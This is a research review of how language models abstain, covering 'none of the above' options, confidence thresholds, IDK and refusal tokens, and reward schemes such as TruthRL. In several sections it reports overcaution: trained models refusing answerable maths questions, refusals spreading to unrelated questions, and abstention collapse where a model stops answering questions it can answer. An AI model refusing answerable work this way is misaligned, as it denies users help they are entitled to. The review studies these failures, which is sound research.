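Suppose a test asks how long a car takes to cover 150 km at 60 km/h, and lists 2, 3 and 4 hours. The answer is 2.5 hours, so the right response is "none of the above", and anyone who can divide 150 by 60 can give it with full confidence. "Insufficient evidence" would be wrong because the question gives enough information to work out the answer, and "I don't know" would be false from someone who has worked it out.

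Now suppose the examiner puts 2.5 back but deletes the speed. The right response is "insufficient evidence". "None of the above" is unjustified, since the trip may well have taken one of the listed times. "I don't know" is true, but it wrongly implies that a better answerer could work out the time from the same text.

If the question is intact and the answerer can't divide, "I don't know" is right and the other two responses are false.

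A confidence threshold can most easily replace "I don't know". Someone who can't divide might give the options probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, so with a threshold of 0.5 they would decline to answer. If the options are 2, 3 and 4 hours, a threshold can fail because the probabilities must sum to one even if every option looks wrong. It would work if the model judged each option separately as true or false and gave them probabilities of, say, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. If the question leaves out the speed, a threshold helps only if the model spreads its probability over several answers. A model that assumes 60 km/h stays confident in 2.5 hours and answers anyway.

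Even a threshold that catches all three cases produces the same response to each, so the response doesn't show whether to correct the options, ask for the speed or find another answerer.

### Making "none of the above" the right answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They replaced the last option with "none of the above", which was correct only when the option it replaced had been correct. Accuracy fell steeply, and calibration on the last option became much worse because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Showing the model 20 solved examples did not help.

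Yet the largest model was well calibrated when it judged single proposed answers as true or false, except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues note that an ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to compare the options. They also trained models to estimate the probability that they know an answer. This estimate concerns the model itself, though they warn that it may partly reflect how hard a question is for anyone.

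Later studies replaced the right answer on every question. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions judged suitable for the change. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) used MMLU and a private Spanish university-entrance exam. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 68 medical questions.

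| Study and test | Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tam and colleagues, MMLU | Average of 28 | 73.8% | 35.0% |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU in English | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% | 9% |
| Same | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| Same | o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Same | DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| Bedi and colleagues, medical | Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% |
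| Same | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% |

When Tam and colleagues replaced a wrong option, rather than the correct one, with "none of the above", average accuracy was 67.4%, so the phrase lowered accuracy mainly when it was the right answer.

Some of the drop may come from faulty questions. If "a fetus" is the right answer and an examiner removes it, "an embryo" becomes defensible. Bedi and colleagues started with 100 questions and kept only the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that "none of the other answers" was correct. The two larger studies relied mainly on automatic filters. But the clinician-checked questions still produced drops of 8.8 to 38.2 percentage points across six models, so faulty questions can't explain the whole effect.

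### Comparison, memory or an unfamiliar phrase?

A model may do well on ordinary tests by picking the best option without checking whether it is correct. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on questions that each model had answered correctly in every order of the options. When shown the wrong options from MMLU questions one at a time, LLaMA 3 70B rejected only 42% of them and GPT-4o rejected 73%.

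They also report that the models' confidence in the strongest wrong option was 84% to 99% of their confidence in the right one. This is weaker evidence, because they averaged only over wrong options the models had accepted.

The same pattern appears in arithmetic errors. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), Gemma and Llama models sometimes reasoned correctly and found that their result was not listed, which was evidence for "none of the above", but then recalculated repeatedly to match a listed number. This kind of failure affected about 29% of Gemma's multiple-choice outputs and 14% of Llama's.

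The comparison account also fits the differences between subjects. Tam and colleagues found that the drop was three to four times as large in business ethics as in college mathematics. In mathematics, a model can work out the answer before it looks at the options, whereas an ethics question often asks which option is best. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had some of the smallest drops, perhaps because they more often work out an answer first.

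Sánchez Salido and colleagues favour the explanation that models memorise right answers from training data and fail when those answers are removed from the options. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU, which is public, and by 50% on the private exam. The gap is in the direction they predict, but it is small, and the exams differ in other ways. Memorisation also doesn't easily explain why accuracy halved on unpublished questions.

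The results on translated questions count against the memorisation account. Models are less likely to have seen a translation, so their scores should drop less on translated questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that they did, but their averages show a slightly larger drop in translation for both exams: 58.4% compared with 56.9% for MMLU, and 50.2% compared with 49.8% for the private exam. Memorising an answer's wording could even help a model notice that the answer is missing. Students' average scores also fell, from 61% to 42%, when "none of the above" was correct in an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite.

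The phrase itself may also make models less likely to choose the option. Only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions already include "none of the above", and Sánchez Salido and colleagues say that it is rarely the right answer in tests generally, though they give no count. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9%, well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it was avoiding the option. Wording also affected the score of a small Llama model, which got 32% with "None of the above" but 13% with "Answer not found".

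However, changing the phrase does not remove the problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the right answers with meaningless tokens and told GPT-4o that it could reply "no answer". It did so on about 60% of the MMLU questions, similar to its rate of 60% to 69% with "none of the above".

Training can make a model less reluctant to choose "none of the above". Tam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with that option, using pairs of right and wrong responses. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% where "none of the above" was right, and fell from 64.1% to 54.7% where it was wrong. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. The same pattern could appear if the model simply became more willing to choose the option, without getting better at recognising when every other answer is wrong.

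The evidence best supports the explanation that models rely on comparing the options and are also somewhat reluctant to choose "none of the above". Memorisation may contribute, but the evidence for that is weak.

### Newer models and explicit instructions

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in October 2026. They took ten-option mathematics questions, deleted the right answer, and let the model choose one of the remaining options or output "ABSTAIN". The prompt told it to abstain if no option was valid. A right answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and abstaining would score 0.

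They then looked only at questions each model had solved in every earlier run. Gemini 3.0 Flash still chose a wrong option on 9.1% of these, GPT-5 on 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. GPT-5-mini did so on 12.8% of the mathematics questions and on 42.2% of a separate set covering many subjects. The failure is less common than in many of the 2025 tests, but it persists even when models have shown they can find the missing answer.

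The wording of the instruction had a large effect. With only the scoring rule, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. Adding an instruction about uncertainty barely changed the rate (32.5%), while adding one about invalid options cut it to 9.1%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the uncertainty instruction raised the rate from 41.1% to 48.2%. These results make sense if "none of the above" and "I don't know" are different judgements. A model that has solved the problem has little uncertainty to report, even though its answer is missing from the list.

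GPT-5-mini chose wrong options on about 13% of the questions whether the penalty was 0.5 or 2 points. As in Chow's rule, the best confidence cut-off for answering depends on the scoring. With 4 points for a right answer and a loss of k for a wrong one, it is k/(4 + k), so raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 raises the best cut-off from 0.11 to 0.33. Either the model was more than 33% confident in most of the wrong options it chose, or it did not adjust its cut-off to the scoring.

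Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gives more direct evidence on whether a threshold could replace the "none of the above" option. The study tested "decision models", which return a probability for each listed choice instead of writing text. In one task, a model had to choose software tools for a request, but Munot gave it only tools drawn at random from other requests, so none was right. Jev, one of these models, still gave its top choice an average probability of 0.78. When the list included "none of the above", Jev chose it 95% of the time.

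Another task used cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which no listed article had been violated. Jev's average top probability was similar, at 0.83, but it chose "none of the above" in only 37% of cases. Another model, Liquid d1, averaged 0.87 and chose that option in 7% of cases.

A cut-off on forced-choice confidence would treat Jev's two groups much the same because their averages are so close. With the explicit option, the model therefore used information that the top probability did not show. The option worked well when the choices were irrelevant to the request and badly when they were plausible but wrong, which again suggests that models can judge a choice's relevance more easily than its correctness. A cut-off on separate true-or-false judgements might do better, but this experiment did not test one.

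### When the question lacks information

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) removed necessary premises, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, from finance exam questions. One question about how far a bond's yield would fall gave too little information to calculate the answer. GPT-5.1-mini chose 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100. Its explanation, that smaller declines were not enough and 30 would be too much, had no support in the question. The answer would still have passed a confidence cut-off of 80.

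Dai and colleagues then replaced 25 with "none of the above". GPT-5.1-mini replied that it could not answer the question, but still chose 20. This test does not separate rejecting every listed answer from having too little evidence to choose one. If the missing premise leaves several answers possible, removing one does not show that the others are wrong, so the justified response is "insufficient evidence". A model that does not choose "none of the above" here may be reasoning correctly.

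A forced true-or-false answer might also hide a judgement of uncertainty. In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) gave Jev statements whose exact probabilities followed from the information supplied, and Jev tended to overstate the probability of "true". Porcedda attributes this to a hidden third share for "uncertain". If the shares are 0.40 for true, 0.37 for uncertain and 0.23 for false, dropping the uncertain share and rescaling the others gives "true" a probability of 0.40/0.63, or about 0.63.

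The formula fits the data fairly well, but Porcedda never observed the third share. The fit assumes that this share comes entirely out of "false" and adjusts two parameters to match the observed bias. A simple tendency to favour "true" could produce the same curve.

### A trained "to be determined" label

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, May 2026) describes a model with a trained label for insufficient evidence. The model uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify pairs of statements as YES, NO or TBD ("to be determined"). Most of the roughly 419,000 training examples come from public datasets in which people judged whether one statement follows from another. YES means the second statement follows from the first, NO means the first contradicts the second, and TBD means neither is true. For instance, "The manager approved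 one new project this quarter" does not establish that the manager approved all new projects.

The main measure is macro F1, the average of the model's F1 scores on the three labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of its examples that the model finds with how often the model is right when it uses that label. On 44,597 test examples, the model's macro F1 was 0.825. When Chandrasekaran forced the same model to choose YES or NO, it fell to 0.495.

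This large gap follows mostly from the design. The correct label for 32% of the test examples is TBD, so a model that can't output it gets an F1 of zero on that label. Even if the model were perfect on the other two labels, its macro F1 could not exceed 0.667. The comparison shows, unsurprisingly, that the third label is useful when it is the right answer for about a third of the examples.

Chandrasekaran also tested thresholds. Withholding predictions on the 10% of examples where the model was least confident raised macro F1 on the rest to 0.863. Thresholds based on entropy or on the gap between the top two labels gave almost the same result. All of these thresholds used the three-label model's probabilities, so they supplement the trained label instead of replacing it. Chandrasekaran acknowledges that a fuller study would train a separate YES/NO model and let it abstain.

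A confident TBD means "insufficient evidence", while a low top probability means the model is unsure which of the three labels is right, which is closer to "I don't know". The proposed deployment rule outputs TBD in both cases, so its output doesn't distinguish them.

In principle, the trained label can carry information that a YES/NO threshold can't. Like a background class, it can distinguish a sentence that has no bearing on a claim from an ambiguous input, such as a sentence that supports the claim on one reading and contradicts it on another. The model learns this difference from the human labels.

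It is unclear how well the model learned when to answer TBD. It labelled 1,729 TBD examples as YES, with an average confidence of 0.74, and 1,143 as NO, with an average of 0.67. It also labelled 2,878 YES or NO examples as TBD, with averages of 0.72 and 0.74. Many of the errors came from pairs of statements that shared words even though one did not settle whether the other was true, so the model had partly learned to judge by surface resemblance. Testing whether a TBD label works better than a confidence threshold would require training a YES/NO model on the same statements and comparing which examples each model declines when both answer the same share of examples.

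## Does training a language model to abstain improve its judgement of when to answer?

Chandrasekaran could take the "to be determined" label from human judgements because whether one statement settles another doesn't depend on who reads it. Whether "I don't know" is the right reply depends on what the model knows, so a training method needs a way to find that out. Most methods use the model's own mistakes. Models trained this way usually make fewer errors, but this could be because they answer more accurately or decline more questions, rather than because they are better at judging when to answer.

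### Moving probability to an IDK token

A language model writes by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ordinary training puts the whole target on the token that actually comes next in the text. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token called IDK to the vocabulary. When the model's top prediction is wrong, their loss moves part of the target to this token:

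target = (1 − λ) · correct token + λ · IDK

λ = 0.5 · (1 − p_correct / p_top)

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 on "France" and 0.3 on IDK. If "France" is already the top prediction, λ is zero. An extra term, −log(1 − p_IDK), then penalises any probability on IDK. The method works on ordinary text and needs no labelled questions.

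IDK never gets more than half of the target probability on any example, but it can still become the model's top output. Suppose the most likely next token has a true probability of p, and the rest is spread over many rare tokens. When a rare token is correct, λ is close to 0.5, so IDK's average target is about (1 − p)/2, which exceeds p when p is below one third. The penalty term lowers this threshold somewhat. The loss therefore roughly amounts to a cut-off on the probability of the most likely token, as in Chow's rule. The match isn't exact. If four tokens are almost equally likely, λ is near zero whichever one is correct, and the model answers with a confidence of about 0.25. In both cases, the ideal IDK output depends only on the probabilities of the ordinary tokens.

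Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mistral 7B on about a billion tokens of text with this loss. They compared it with the original model using a sampling rule. The rule draws several answers from the model, groups them by meaning, and gives an answer only if one group holds more than half of them. The table converts their precision and recall figures into right and wrong answers per 100 questions, with the rest declined.

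| Test | Original model | After IDK training | Original model with sampling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.0 right, 48.0 wrong | 52.0 right, 19.7 wrong | 52.5 right, 24.1 wrong |
| PopQA | 35.5 right, 64.5 wrong | 20.5 right, 5.7 wrong | 20.4 right, 9.3 wrong |
| LAMA Google-RE | 48.1 right, 51.9 wrong | 40.6 right, 16.5 wrong | 38.9 right, 16.6 wrong |
| LAMA T-REx | 71.2 right, 28.8 wrong | 65.5 right, 8.5 wrong | 65.4 right, 8.9 wrong |
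| LAMA SQuAD | 45.8 right, 54.2 wrong | 44.3 right, 17.2 wrong | 44.5 right, 18.9 wrong |

IDK training removed most of the errors. The loss of right answers ranged from none on TriviaQA to 15 per 100 questions on PopQA, or 42% of what the model had been getting right. The sampling rule, which involves no training, did nearly as well on the three LAMA tests but clearly worse on TriviaQA and PopQA. A simpler cut-off, based on the probability of the answer's first token, did much worse on TriviaQA, with only 41.1 right answers. Whether training seems to help therefore depends heavily on which confidence score it is compared with.

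Excess caution does not explain all of the correct answers lost after training. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the trained model's incorrect outputs and found that the original model had answered 9% of those questions correctly. Both models gave the same wrong answer to 68.5% of the questions.

The training was also fragile. With no cap on λ and no penalty term, the model learned to put most of its probability on IDK whatever the input. Even with both safeguards, training still failed for the two smallest models tested, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model predicted no tokens correctly. Cohen and colleagues traced this to the IDK token's starting probability, which was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, making the loss and its gradients very large.

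### Putting the decision before the reply

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, put one of two special tokens at the start of every training reply, "refuse" if the reply declines and "respond" otherwise. After training, the model predicts one of these tokens before it writes anything else. A developer can adjust the refusal rate without retraining by changing the threshold that the probability of "refuse" must reach.

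In one study, researchers trained Llama 3 8B on about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 "contrast" examples, which resemble questions the model should refuse but have good answers. Some refusals are due to missing knowledge, and others have different reasons, such as incomplete questions, requests for a personal opinion and safety. People chose the categories in advance, so the labels do not depend on what this model knows.

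Adding the tokens raised the F1 score for refusing from 0.918 to 0.940, even with no threshold. The model refused more of the questions it should refuse in all five categories, and the share of contrast questions it wrongly refused fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. A stricter or looser cut-off can't reduce both kinds of error at once, so the tokens improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse. Jain and colleagues suspect that the size of the benefit depends on the model and the training settings.

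Thresholding helped less. Setting the cut-off for "refuse" at 0.1 raised the share of contrast questions wrongly refused to 22.8% and lowered F1 to 0.938. In a version with a separate token for each category, lowering the threshold for only two categories raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946. But the researchers chose those thresholds using the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

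The reply usually followed the token. The model declined in 1,019 of 1,048 cases after "refuse" and answered in 277 of 323 after "respond". Many of the mismatches after "refuse" came from requests for opinions, where the model said it had none and then summarised the evidence.

Refusal also spread to questions that the training data did not cover. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions about recent or undated events, its refusal rate on TriviaQA rose from about 0% to about 15%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events to the training data prevented this. The model had partly learned to refuse more often in general, and it needed examples of both questions to refuse and questions to answer to learn when to refuse.

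### Labelling the model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, based the labels on what each model knew. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. Then they trained it on each question followed by the correct answer and either "I am sure", if the model had been right, or "I am unsure", if it had been wrong. This trained the model to give the correct answer even to questions it had missed, but to mark that answer as unsure.

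The main measure in the R-Tuning paper was average precision, which ranks the answers from most to least confident and averages the share that are right at successive cut-offs. For LLaMA 13B on MMLU exam questions, R-Tuning scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. But for LLaMA 7B on unfamiliar topics in another dataset, ParaRel, R-Tuning scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, at 74.6 compared with 78.1.

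Average precision measures both how often a model answers correctly and how well it ranks its answers. A model that ranks its answers at random has an average precision roughly equal to its accuracy, so the score rises when the model answers more questions correctly, even if its ranking is no better.

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version of R-Tuning that labels a training question "unsure" when ten sampled answers disagree a lot. On familiar ParaRel topics with LLaMA 13B, the R-Tuning model scored 95.4. An ordinarily fine-tuned model, with agreement among ten sampled answers as its confidence, scored 89.4. This surprised them because estimating uncertainty directly on the test questions should be more accurate than learning it from training questions. They suggest that learning to express uncertainty puts information about confidence into the model's hidden states,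 but they did not examine those states.

They also used the R-Tuned model's certainty to rank the other model's answers, and the score fell to 79.7. The same answers had scored 89.4 when ranked by sampling, so the learned certainty ranked them worse. The same happened in 10 of 12 such comparisons. The test is somewhat unfair to R-Tuning, because the model learned to judge its own answers and not another model's. Still, the R-Tuned model also answered more accurately, so better judgement can't fully explain its higher score.

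R-Tuned models refused between 87% and 99% of questions that rest on a false premise or an invented concept, compared with 1% to 35% for ordinarily fine-tuned models. But a model can also reach a high refusal rate on unanswerable questions by refusing too often in general. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a variant on factual questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" whenever all of 256 sampled answers were wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model solved 83.0% of questions, while the variant abstained on 91.3%.

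### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies and training makes highly rewarded ones more likely. The TruthRL method of Wei and colleagues pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In the general version, abstaining pays a. If an answer has a probability p of being right, it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. Answering is better than abstaining when 2p − 1 is greater than a, that is, when

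p > (1 + a)/2

If the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the model should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 25%. The threshold rises to 50% for a reward of 0 and 75% for a reward of 0.5. At −1, abstaining is penalised as much as an error, so the model should always answer.

Wei and colleagues used the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of replies to each question. It calculates each reply's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. When a is 0, an abstention has a positive advantage if the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, and a negative one if it contains more right answers. The model's own success rate therefore replaces "I don't know" labels, and it stays up to date as the model changes.

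TruthRL trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. The original model was right on 48.8% of questions and wrong on 43.5%. TruthRL training raised right answers to 56.6% and cut wrong ones to 19.4%. When errors and abstentions both received a reward of −1, the model learned to answer almost everything, with 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. Compared with that model, the TruthRL model gave 20 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and about four fewer right ones.

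This is a good trade-off, but a cut-off on the second model's confidence might have achieved something similar, and Wei and colleagues did not test one at matched coverage.

### Answering better or choosing better

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (October 2026) made that comparison. It first splits an abstaining model's risk into two parts, which are easiest to see in an example with 100 questions.

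Suppose a model originally gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. After abstention training, it declines 20 questions. The original model was wrong on 16 of those and right on 4, so abstaining removes 16 errors and leaves 24. On the 80 questions it still answers, training corrects 7 answers that were wrong and spoils 3 that were right, a net gain of 4. That leaves 20 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 25%. In general,

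risk = r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis · (1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the original error rate and c is coverage. G_dis, the "distinguishing ability", is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong, also called rejection precision. G_ans, the "answering ability", is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of questions answered. In the example, G_dis is 16/20 = 0.8, G_ans is 4/80 = 0.05, and the formula gives 0.5 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.25. A cut-off on the original model can't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero. If it also declined 16 wrong answers and 4 right ones, its risk would be 24/80, or 30%.

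The study applied this split to TruthRL, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) without retrieval. It compared TruthRL with confidence cut-offs on the original models, set so that they answered the same share of questions. The weakest confidence score, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, had a rejection precision of 59.5%. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 74.8%. The strongest score, semantic entropy, samples ten more answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Its rejection precision was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for TruthRL. Semantic entropy scored higher in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

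TruthRL also improved the answers in all nine combinations, with an average G_ans of 5.07%. It seemed better at both answering and choosing what to decline when compared with the weakest score, but it was better only at answering when compared with semantic entropy. Feng and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, training for accuracy alone should work just as well. To test this, the researchers trained the same models with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. They then trained a probe to predict from the model's hidden state whether an answer was right, and counted the model as abstaining when the probe's score fell below a cut-off. They compared this method with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO, a 2026 method that adjusts the advantage of abstaining during training. The table gives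 the average risk over the nine combinations, with coverage matched in each row. The TruthRL row averages three values of the abstention reward.

| Method trained to abstain | Its risk | Original model with semantic-entropy cut-off | Accuracy-trained model with probe cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.2% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

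Training for accuracy and then applying a threshold gave an average risk 8.1 percentage points lower than R-Tuning, 9.4 points lower than UCPO and 1.5 points lower than TruthRL. R-Tuning and UCPO also did worse than applying a threshold to a model with no further training.

The result for TruthRL is much less decisive. The accuracy-trained model had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, where the advantage was 5.05 points. On the other two models, the accuracy-trained version was 0.30 points worse on average. The experiment therefore shows that a separate cut-off can match TruthRL, but not that it is generally better.

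Accuracy training raised accuracy in every combination, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, but it often made the model's confidence signals worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The decline was largest in Llama 3.1 8B, where token probabilities, self-evaluation and semantic entropy all became less accurate, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The probe was less affected because the researchers fitted a new one to the hidden states of each trained model. The hidden states therefore still contained information about errors after accuracy training, although the model's outputs reflected it less well.

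### What the split can hide

The formula is arithmetically exact, but its two terms may not measure the abilities they are named after. Rejection precision measures how often abstentions fall on questions the original model got wrong, but training has changed the model that decides when to abstain.

Another model might start with 60 right and 40 wrong. Training corrects six answers and spoils six others, so the model would still get 60 right if it had to answer everything. It then declines 20 questions: the six spoiled ones and 14 that it has always got wrong. Every refusal is justified, because the model would have been wrong on all 20. But the original model was right on the six spoiled questions, so rejection precision is only 14/20, or 70%. All six corrected answers are among the 80 that remain, so the answering ability is 6/80, or 7.5%. The risk is 25%, as in the earlier example. Under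 this split, the improvement appears to come from better answers, although the model is no more accurate than before and has only avoided its new mistakes.

The opposite error is also possible. If the model learned an answer during training but still declines to give it, rejection precision counts the refusal as correct because the original model could not answer correctly.

A direct test would be to make the trained model answer the questions it had declined and count its errors. The study did not do this for TruthRL, so the near tie of 84.3% and 84.6% doesn't prove equal judgement. But the main comparison of risks doesn't depend on the split, because it uses only the final right and wrong answers. The size of the answering gain is also plausible. An average G_ans of 5.07% of answered questions is about three extra right answers per 100 questions asked, and accuracy training alone produced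 a gain of 2.4 to 5.9.

One further experiment suggests that abstention training may help after all. The researchers fitted a probe to the answers that Qwen3-8B gave after TruthRL training, and used it to withhold some of them. On Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination sometimes beat the accuracy-trained model at low coverage, but the accuracy-trained model did better near TruthRL's coverage. On TriviaQA, the two were about the same. The probe can only lower coverage, because the TruthRL model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

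### Why the reward barely moved coverage

By the formula above, raising the abstention reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the ideal threshold from 25% to 75%, so the model should answer far fewer questions. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, coverage varied by less than five points across this range in eight of the nine combinations. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, it fell from 73.9% to 72.7%. The exception was Llama on PopQA, where coverage rose from 38.2% to 45.5% when it should have fallen.

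In a test of a wider range of abstention rewards, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question when the reward was −1, the same as for an error. At −0.9, it answered far fewer, even though the ideal policy there is to abstain only when the chance of being correct is below 5%. Raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

The way GRPO scales rewards could explain this pattern. The study sampled five replies per question. Suppose four are wrong and one is an abstention. With an abstention reward of 0, the average reward is −0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the abstention's advantage is 0.8/0.4 = 2. With an abstention reward of −0.9, the average is −0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantage is 0.08/0.04, again 2. In any group without a right answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the abstention reward, as long as abstaining has a higher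 reward than an error. The size of the abstention reward can affect the advantage only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar cancellation for models that rarely answer. If a group contains one answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's advantage depends only on whether it is right. The effective confidence threshold for answering is then 50%, whatever penalty for errors the designer chose.

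Coverage sometimes changes with the reward. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG with retrieved documents, they found abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% for rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The documents may have produced more groups with all three kinds of reply, which would let the reward have an effect, but neither study tested this explanation.

Che and colleagues also describe a more serious failure, in which a model stops answering questions that it can answer. Let s be the probability that the model answers, computed from a logit v. The training signal on v is s(1 − s) times the expected gain from answering. The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 when s is 0.5, but about 0.001 when s is 0.001. Reinforcement learning normally includes a penalty, the KL term, that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. This pull on v contains the same factor, so once the model has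 almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty can quickly make it start again.

A model that learned a separate logit for every question would avoid this problem and end up close to Chow's rule. Real models share parameters across questions, so if answering everything loses points on average, training on the hard questions lowers the logit for the easy ones too.

In one experiment, the first token from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, had to be either "answer" or "refuse". On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer the same questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model stopped answering almost entirely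 just as fast, and recovered after about 6,000 steps, though only one run tested this.

Here, the abstain output was a far worse guide to what the model knew than its answers were. But Che and colleagues chose a mixture of questions that met their conditions for collapse. The TruthRL models in the October study still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, so they did not collapse like this, and reward scaling seems to explain their flat coverage better.

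UCPO's changing advantages are meant to counter this kind of collapse, but they did not solve the problem, at least in the October study. UCPO answered fewer questions than TruthRL (with an abstention reward of 0) in seven of the nine combinations, and it had the highest risk of the three methods in the table above.

### Reasons to train for abstention anyway

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models guess because their tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it abstains on those 30 and about 73 if it guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues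 examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it lower than an answer containing errors.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question's instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. On average, answering then scores higher than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t. For a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) This is the same trade-off as giving 0.5 points for an abstention in TruthRL, where an error then scores 1.5 points less than abstaining and a right answer scores 0.5 more.

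Wei and colleagues' results fit the argument, because training with a right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention. But a model with an external cut-off would also lose points on the same benchmarks whenever it abstained. The argument is therefore a reason to change how tests are graded, but it offers little help in deciding whether the model itself should choose when to abstain. Stated targets may even favour an external cut-off, because a developer can set it to any t, while a model trained to abstain has to learn to adjust its behaviour when the target changes.

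A stronger reason to train for abstention is that a confidence cut-off can fail on questions that have no answer, as it did on the finance questions with missing premises. The October study did not test this, because all its questions had known answers. R-Tuning's high refusal rates on unanswerable questions suggest that training can help, although its behaviour on GSM8K shows why the same test must also include answerable questions. Trained abstention also avoids the ten extra answers per question that semantic entropy needs. A probe takes little compute to run, but someone has to collect labelled answers and fit it again whenever the model changes.

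Another option is to train the model's confidence without training it to abstain. Che and colleagues have the model answer every question and report a confidence c, and they apply a threshold only when the model is in use. The reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probabilities. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is highest when c equals q, so the model has an incentive to report its true chance of being right. Because it always answers, there is no probability of answering that could shrink to zero and block learning.

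The weight α matters because the Brier part alone can reward a model for becoming less accurate. A calibrated model with a q of 0.3 receives 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 from that part, but a model that is always wrong and reports a confidence of 0 receives 1. With α at 2, the totals are 1.39 and 1, so the more accurate model gets the higher reward. Che and colleagues prove that any α above 1 has this effect. They describe *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) as the closest earlier method, since it also combined a reward for correctness with a Brier score on the model's reported confidence.

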